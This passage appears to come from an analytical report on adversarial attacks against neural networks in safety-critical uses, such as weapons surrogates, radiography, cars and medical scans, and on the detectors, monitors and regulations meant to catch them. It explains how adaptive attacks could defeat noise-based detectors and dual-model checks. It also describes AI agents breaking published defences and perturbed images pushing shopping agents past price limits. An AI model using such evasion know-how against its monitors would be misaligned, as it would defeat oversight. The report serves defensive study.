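Sensor faults are not deliberate, so the resulting errors should rarely match the worst case. The chance of a match depends on how many inputs matter. In the radiograph example, the worst-case change moved the score a thousand times as far as a typical random one. In the surrogate example, with 100 equally important measurements, the ratio is only ten.

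Roy and colleagues calculated an effective number of sensitive inputs for the heat-exchanger surrogates they attacked. They used the formula for the participation ratio, Salvatore and colleagues' measure of dimension, but replaced the variances with the size of the output's response to each input. The effective number was about 32 out of 102 for two of the designs, 4.4 for another and 1.0 for the last. For a single predicted quantity, the square root of this number is the ratio of the effect of a worst-case change to all the inputs to that of a typical random change. If the sensitivity of one quantity were spread across the inputs in the same way as that of the whole output, the ratios would be about 5.7, 2.1 and 1. Ordinary faults that reach the sensitive inputs could therefore do much of the worst-case damage. In Roy and colleagues' tests, random changes to a few inputs succeeded less than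 9% of the time, probably in part because they usually missed the sensitive inputs.

### Surrogate models under worst-case inputs

The heat-exchanger study is the closest published test to the second illustration, though it concerns energy systems, not weapons. Changing one of the 102 inputs moved the prediction by more than 20% in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the design. In every successful single-input attack, the output stayed within three standard deviations of normal predictions, a common alarm threshold. Attacks on three or more inputs were much easier to detect this way.

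One surrogate design was harder to push to extreme predictions because it could output only mixtures of 32 fixed patterns. No attack moved its prediction by more than 40%, even with ten inputs altered. Perturbations made for one design worked on another only 2% to 36% of the time, so Roy and colleagues suggest comparing surrogates of different designs. This comparison would expose many attacks, but a false measurement that really does imply a different answer would make all of their predictions wrong.

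These results measure how far each surrogate moved from its own earlier prediction, which mixes the two kinds of error in the equation above. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) separates them by running the physics simulation on each altered input. A good surrogate's output should then change as much as the simulation's. In one fluid-flow example, an attack raised the loss between surrogate and simulation from 34.8 to 263.9, a factor of about 7.6. This is stronger evidence of a fault in the surrogate because the comparison accounts for the change in the true answer.

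The same idea can be used as a defence. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, searched for inputs on which a surrogate did badly, ran the simulation on similar inputs and added the correct answers to the training data. They also put a small network in front of the surrogate to compress each input and filter out disturbances. Every method they compared was limited to 600 simulations. On a simple one-dimensional flow problem, the combined method reduced the error under attack from 12.15% to 0.83%. Error on unaltered inputs also fell, from 3.27% to 1.21%, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

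The 0.83% error under attack is probably too low. The attack could choose a perturbation of zero, so on the same inputs the worst-case error should be at least the 1.21% measured without an attack. Either the search missed worse perturbations or the two figures come from different inputs. The perturbations were also not small. Each was a smooth bump across about a third of the input, with a maximum height of 30% to 60% of the input's usual peak. The experiment supports training on altered inputs with their correct answers, but it does not establish how well this defence would work on a weapons simulation with many more variables.

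Fusion researchers face a similar problem without an attacker. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on a million simulations of laser-driven implosions. Its average error was 1.4%. They then trained a second network to design laser pulses to produce a chosen result, using the surrogate's gradient to correct the designs. An adversarial attack uses nearly the same calculation, and this method could favour pulses that work only in the surrogate.

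They therefore ran designs from their two best models through the original simulation. The designs missed their targets by an average of 1.93% and 1.65% according to the surrogate, and by 2.07% and 2.01% in the simulation. The surrogate underestimated the average miss both times, but only slightly. Since these are averages, a few designs could still have been much worse, and an engineer would need to simulate the particular pulse chosen for an experiment.

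*Improved Surrogates in Inertial Confinement Fusion with Manifold and Cycle Consistencies* (2019) reports that a surrogate model is more robust to small local perturbations if it is also trained so that its outputs can be mapped back to the original inputs. This robustness may not extend to worst-case perturbations.

### Cooling towers and radiographs

Sandia researchers have demonstrated the weakness on pictures of nuclear facilities. Their work concerned safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Deep Deception* (Farley, Gastelum and Shead, 2022) used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a very small perturbation that changes the network's output. One nearly invisible change made a network stop recognising a cooling tower, and another made it detect a cooling tower where there was none.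 The paper also showed that changing one pixel can be enough to cause an error.

The first error could hide a possible reactor from an inspector, and the second could waste an inspector's time. These examples show that such images exist, but not how often the attack works. They are not direct evidence about the condition of a US warhead, but they show that people at a weapons laboratory were studying the problem by 2022.

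Researchers at the Nevada National Security Site have worked on networks for weapons radiography. In *Physics-informed deep learning with uncertainty quantification for weapons radiography*, Lund, Howard and colleagues explain that the site has few images and often changes its equipment or design between experiments. They began developing a way to detect images that differ too much from the training images for a network to handle. This could catch a new experimental set-up, but it might miss an adversarial example, which may look almost identical to an ordinary image.

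A later stage of the work added error bars. In *Physics-Informed Deep Learning with Uncertainty Quantification for Weapons Radiography*, Gonzalez, Adams and colleagues used 179,072 public images of metal oxides in place of radiographs. Their networks predicted how much light each sample absorbs across the visible spectrum. The researchers switched off parts of a network at random to get slightly different predictions, then took the average as the answer and used the spread to set the error bars.

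Accuracy on this substitute task was uneven. For several samples, the prediction was no better than the average of all the spectra, and Gonzalez and colleagues concluded that the methods needed more work before anyone used them on the site's own data. They reported no adversarial test. Error bars based on the spread of several predictions could also miss an attack. If five predictions average 10 and range from 9.8 to 10.2, a perturbation that lowers each by 2 changes the average to 8 but leaves the spread the same.

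The networks also compressed each image from 12,288 values to 100. One of the two compression methods keeps only the 100 directions in which the images vary most. This step would typically reduce the length of random noise to about 9% of its original value, so it is a useful filter against ordinary noise. But an attacker who knew the method could put the whole perturbation into the 100 directions it keeps.

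### What secrecy leaves unknown

Livermore has the broadest public research programme on this weakness. Kailkhura told LLNL writers that the laboratory often has small or complex data sets, which raise the chance of "something going wrong with the model". In a talk on mission-critical uses, Kailkhura called current AI techniques "quite brittle" and presented the laboratory's work on "Red AI", its name for designing adversarial examples. Much of the programme's published evidence, including the scaling study on CIFAR-10, comes from ordinary pictures.

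The public record includes research and expressions of concern, but no known incident in which an adversarial perturbation led to a wrong judgement about a US nuclear weapon. It also includes no worst-case test of a surrogate or an inspection network in use on the stockpile. The laboratories may have run such tests and classified the results. Outsiders also do not know how heavily the laboratories rely on any network's answer, who reviews it or how large the safety margins are, so they cannot estimate the probability of a serious error.

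The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes a common risk assessment for stewardship and for command and control, including simulated attacks on both the AI system and its operators. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls for independent reviews in every country with nuclear weapons, on the grounds that governments have only a limited understanding of the risks. NTI is concerned mainly with AI that shapes decisions in a crisis.

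Some of the uncertainty could be reduced without releasing secrets. Ahrens and colleagues want the laboratories to create open challenge problems and substitute applications that resemble their classified work, so that outside researchers can contribute. Worst-case tests on those substitutes would be more relevant to stewardship than results on cooling towers or heat exchangers.

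## Whether the failure needs an attacker, and what the surrounding system can catch

A weapons laboratory with closed computers and trusted staff has few likely attackers, and so do most hospitals. Some researchers conclude that such places can largely ignore adversarial perturbations. Random changes to thousands of inputs almost never line up with the direction that moves the answer most, so in their view the weakness matters only where someone has a reason and a way to exploit it. Others measure the worst case even where they are sure nobody is attacking, to learn how far an answer could move if the inputs contained errors their checks cannot detect.

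### A demon in the detector

In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) take the second approach with networks that search collider data for rare particles. Physicists train these networks on simulated collisions and then apply them to real ones. They check the simulation against real data one quantity at a time, such as the total mass of a jet (a narrow spray of particles). But a deep network also uses subtle relationships among about 200 measurements per jet, and nobody can fully check those relationships by experiment. A slightly wrong simulation could therefore pass every check and still mislead the network.

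To estimate the possible damage, Nachman and Shimmin imagine a "demon" that alters the detector's readings to confuse the network as much as possible while remaining hard to notice. They state that no such demon exists, but imagining one helps set a limit on the damage, because if the demon cannot spoil a result, no undetected error of the same kind and size can.

One version of the demon was a second neural network, which learned a single rule for altering every jet slightly. It had to leave the mass and momentum of ordinary jets almost unchanged, since physicists check those. The damage is measured by

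relative discovery significance = (share of real signals kept) / √(share of background kept)

which is 1 for a network that does nothing useful. The network with detailed measurements scored about 2.5 at its best, and the demon lowered its score by about 25%, while the usual checks looked normal. A search that should have reached five standard deviations, the customary threshold for a discovery, would reach only 3.75. Since significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, physicists would need about 1.8 times as much data to make up the loss.

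A simpler network, which used only four quantities chosen by physicists, lost about 15% of its score, falling from about 1.5 to 1.3. The detailed network still scored higher after the attack, at roughly 1.9, so the network that loses less under attack is not always the better choice.

Nachman and Shimmin acknowledge that their attack may not be the strongest possible, so a small loss in performance would not prove that a network is safe. A large loss shows that a certain error in the simulation would matter, but not that the error is present. The worst case is most useful as a first screen. If a verifier proves that the worst case stays within the safety margin, an engineer does not need to know the direction of the disturbances. If it exceeds the margin, someone has to measure the disturbances that actually occur. The same reasoning applies to surrogate models in stockpile stewardship, where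 experiments can check only part of what a simulation predicts.

### What real attackers do

There is little sign that attackers use gradients, even where attackers certainly exist. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack machine-learning systems prefer simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against perturbations low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

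They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in the training set. In a small sample of the rest, attackers used tricks that had been around for decades. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the first- and third-place teams needed only 320 and 608 queries, and both relied solely on their knowledge of phishing.

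This evidence can miss successful attacks. A good adversarial example makes a network confidently wrong, so it would not appear among pages about which the detector was uncertain. A victim who never noticed an attack would not report it to a database. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

Later work has not filled the gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect intruders on computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim. It adds that outsiders don't have these systems' weights and can't easily query them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases and notes that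 in some of them academics attacked a working system without malice, so it is unclear who would attack one with malicious intent.

An attacker can also produce adversarial examples by trial and error, so the absence of gradients is less reassuring than it sounds. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises the possibility of this trial-and-error approach for malware.

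Spammers and phishers also differ from the attackers a hospital or weapons laboratory might face. They send millions of messages and need only a few to get through, so they favour methods that take little money or effort. A saboteur inside a laboratory may care about a single component and may already have the network's weights. We can therefore infer little from evidence about spam about which methods a saboteur would choose.

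### Stickers on road signs

Tests on commercial cars show that laboratory results can fall far short in a finished product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for a 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a network. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the stickers on two public networks and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

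The cars drove past stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine. The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, public network, car and sign, with three runs each. The attack worked in every run for two combinations and never worked for the other 28. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the original papers.

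Both successes were on the stop-sign function of the same car. One came from the attack with the lowest success rate in its original paper (18.9%), while the attack with the highest (89.8%) failed on every car. Laboratory transfer rates were a poor guide to which product would fail. Three runs are also a small sample, since an attack that works 40% of the time would succeed in all three about 6% of the time.

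Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign. Such a car needs to recognise a sign only once, so a hiding attack has to succeed whenever the car could recognise the sign. If a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of 20 independent moments, it has only a 12% chance of hiding it throughout. An attack that makes a car see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, so a 10% chance at each of 20 such moments gives it an 88% chance overall.

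Memory cannot explain all of the results, however, because the car that failed had this memory and the one car without it resisted every sticker. Successive moments are also not independent, since a sticker that works at 20 metres will often work at 19. Still, the example shows that the system around a network can make one attack much harder and another much easier without any change to the network.

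### Whether AI agents make attacks cheaper

Finding a way around a defence used to take an expert days or weeks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could do it alone. They gave each agent a paper describing a defence for image classifiers, along with its code, and asked for adversarial images that defeat the defence. The test has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones written as teaching exercises.

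Carlini and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper, in March 2025, that the best agent broke 21% of the published defences. In the conference version that July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and all the agents together broke 37%. Together, the agents broke 87% of the exercises, so working with untidy research code accounted for much of the remaining difficulty. Agents have since become far better at programming, and these figures probably understate what they can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have invented algorithms for attacking language models, and that these algorithms outperform more than 30 earlier methods.

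Ordinary hacking has become easier too. *ExploitGym* (2026) gave AI agents two hours to turn a software flaw into a working attack, with standard defences switched off. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. Switching the defences on substantially reduced their success but did not eliminate it.

An attacker picks the easiest route to a goal, so perturbations need not become more common if every route becomes easier. But one kind of attack can also make another possible. To perturb a scan, someone must first reach the file, and an agent that breaks into the image archive can do that. Once inside, the attacker could simply change the network's report, but perturbing the scan leaves a record that looks consistent, because the scan appears normal to a doctor and the report gives the network's actual answer to that scan. Easier hacking could therefore make perturbations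 more practical against a target that checks its records.

### Detectors that add noise

One safeguard is to detect altered inputs before anyone acts on the network's answer. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a simple detector for radiology that needs no additional network.

1. Run the network on the image and record its score for disease, between 0 and 1.
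2. Add random noise, typically with a standard deviation of 0.03, and run the network again.
3. Repeat with new noise eight times and take the median change in the score.
4. Raise an alarm if the change is larger than twice the standard deviation of the changes seen on unaltered images.

In tests with three networks on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina, the detector on average caught 94.8% of the images altered by four standard attacks and raised a false alarm on 3.0% of the unaltered ones. Its lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for one-step attacks on retinal photographs.

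Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not try to make an adaptive attack against the detector, although the paper concludes by citing "the inability to craft an adaptive attack". They argue that an attack that survives noise is hard to create because noise destroys the perturbation, but the perturbation is still fully present after the noise is added. The detector probably works because the attacks in the test stopped as soon as the label changed. This left each image just inside the wrongly labelled region, with most nearby images still labelled correctly.

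An attacker who knew about the detector would carry on and look for a perturbation δ that minimises

the average over random noise η of L(x + δ + η, t)

where t is the wrong label. This takes only an average of the gradient over many noisy copies, the technique that defeated randomised defences in 2018. If it succeeds, the answer is wrong both with and without noise, the score hardly changes, and the detector stays silent. The attack may need a larger perturbation than the ordinary one, and how much larger is the measurement that the paper lacks.

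*The Odds Are Odd* (Roth and others, 2019) also proposed a detector that compares a network's scores before and after adding noise. Tramèr and others broke it in 2020, along with twelve other defences. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defences of various kinds that later analysis showed to be ineffective. No experiment supports the claim that nobody could craft an adaptive attack, and these earlier failures give reason to doubt it.

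The main detection figures also leave out attacks that failed to change the network's answer. The detector caught 86.1% of attacked images in a test on chest X-rays when these were included. This drop is less serious than it looks because a failed attack does not mislead anyone.

False alarms are a greater practical problem when attacks are rare. If attackers altered 10 of 100,000 scans, the detector would catch nine or ten and raise about 3,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 300 would be real, so staff would soon learn to dismiss them.

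### A monitor for aircraft

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) uses noise in a similar way for a different purpose. Its monitor decides whether an aircraft system may rely on each of a network's answers or should pass it to a person. The monitor makes 1,000 copies of the input with random noise added, counts how many receive the same label as the original, and accepts the answer if the count is above a threshold. The threshold and the amount of noise vary by class because some classes are much more stable than others.

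They tested it on CIFAR-10 with two networks and a perturbation budget of 0.005, and compared it with LID, an earlier detector that examines activity inside the network.

| | DEM | LID |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures caught, by class | 86% to 99% | 30% to 57% |
| Genuine pictures accepted, by class | 50% to 99% | 74% to 92% |

The monitor was right about nearly all the frog pictures on one network, but it sent about half of the genuine cat pictures to a person, which would be impractical in a cockpit. A second version sends only the doubtful middle group to a person and rejects the inputs with the lowest counts outright. Katz and colleagues say that the results as a whole do not meet aerospace standards. Regulators accept a catastrophic failure about once in a billion hours of operation. If a network made one decision an hour and erred once in 100, a monitor that caught 90% of its errors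 would leave one in 1,000. To reach one in a billion, the monitor could miss at most one error in ten million.

The tests of this monitor and the radiology detector excluded every picture that the network misclassified without an adversarial perturbation, so they don't show how many ordinary errors either safeguard would catch. This gap matters more to an operator who faces no attacker. A network can misclassify an unfamiliar scan and keep the same wrong answer when noise is added.

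### Two models, or two sensors

Another safeguard runs two networks and acts only when they agree. Suppose each is wrong on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. But if the second network is wrong in 30% of the cases where the first is, both are wrong on 0.3%, which is 30 times as often. Networks trained on similar data tend to make errors on the same inputs, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

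An attacker makes the overlap much larger. The last three rows below give the share of attacked inputs on which both networks are wrong, assuming the perturbation always fools the first.

| Situation | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs, independent errors | 0.01% |
| Ordinary inputs, 30% overlap | 0.3% |
| Perturbation that transfers as often as the stickers did to commercial cars | 6.67% |
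| Perturbation that transfers at the average rate in the original sticker papers | 51.6% |
| Perturbation computed against both networks at once | up to 100% |

Even the lowest transfer rate is 667 times the figure for independent errors. The last row does not depend on transfer, because an attacker with both sets of weights can add the two losses and follow the gradient of the sum. Comparing the networks' outputs helps somewhat more when there are many labels, since two networks that are both wrong may still disagree. Even without an attack, one network is wrong and the other right on about 2% of inputs if their errors are independent, and somebody has to settle those cases.

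Different sensors give better protection than different networks, because a pattern computed to fool a camera does not fool a lidar. But an attacker who can alter the object itself may fool both. Cao and others (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, optimised the shape of a solid object so that driving software that combined both sensors failed to detect it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in their tests, and they could make the object with a 3D printer. Having several sensors therefore doesn't guarantee protection, and a designer should ask what single change could disturb all of them.

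Checking an answer against a separate record can work well. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes perturbed pictures that lead AI shopping agents to break a price limit. The attack succeeded about 82% of the time without a defence and more than half the time with adversarially trained vision networks. A verification step before the agent acted reduced the success rate to the low teens, and adding a robust network brought it below 10%. The combination also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 96% to the high 80s.

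### A person who checks the answer

People are a useful check because the perturbations that fool a network rarely change what a person sees. They are less useful for spotting the tampering itself, as suggested by how widely radiologists varied in detecting it when shown altered mammograms. The patient needs the doctor to reach an independent diagnosis, whether or not the doctor notices the tampering.

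Doctors who see the network's answer first often fail to catch its errors. Dratsch and others (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggested rating was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from about 80% to 20%. The study involved no perturbations, but a successful perturbation would also present a doctor with a wrong suggestion.

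A hospital can reduce this effect by having the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the network's. This loses much of the time the network saves, and it does not help when the network selects which scans a doctor sees. For those uses, people would have to read a random sample of the scans the network passed.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, the most explicit law on adversarial examples, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 15, providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples. They may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup plans, so the network itself need not be robust. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical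 devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices lists evasion, in which someone crafts an input to deceive a model, among the threats a manufacturer should consider. Such guidance states what the agency expects to see in an application but is not binding.

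The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines terms for attacks on machine learning in a 2025 classification. The classification separates evasion from poisoning, which corrupts a model's training, and from attacks on privacy. It also sorts attackers by their aims, abilities and knowledge of the model. It describes defences and their limits but sets no requirements.

Aviation comes closest to having a numerical limit for such failures. Katz and colleagues note that the European aviation regulator treats robustness to adversarial conditions as a prerequisite for trustworthy AI. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours applies to all of an aircraft's systems, including any that use neural networks. But that limit governs how often a system fails, and a worst-case perturbation has no natural rate of occurrence.

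None of these documents sets the size of perturbation that a network must withstand. A single figure would make little sense, since 8/255 means something different for a photograph than for a pressure reading. Without a set size, one supplier could test a network at 1/255 with a one-step attack, another could test at 8/255 with AutoAttack, and both could describe their products as tested for adversarial robustness. A buyer has to ask which norm, budget and attack the supplier used, and why the supplier thinks the budget covers what could happen to the input.
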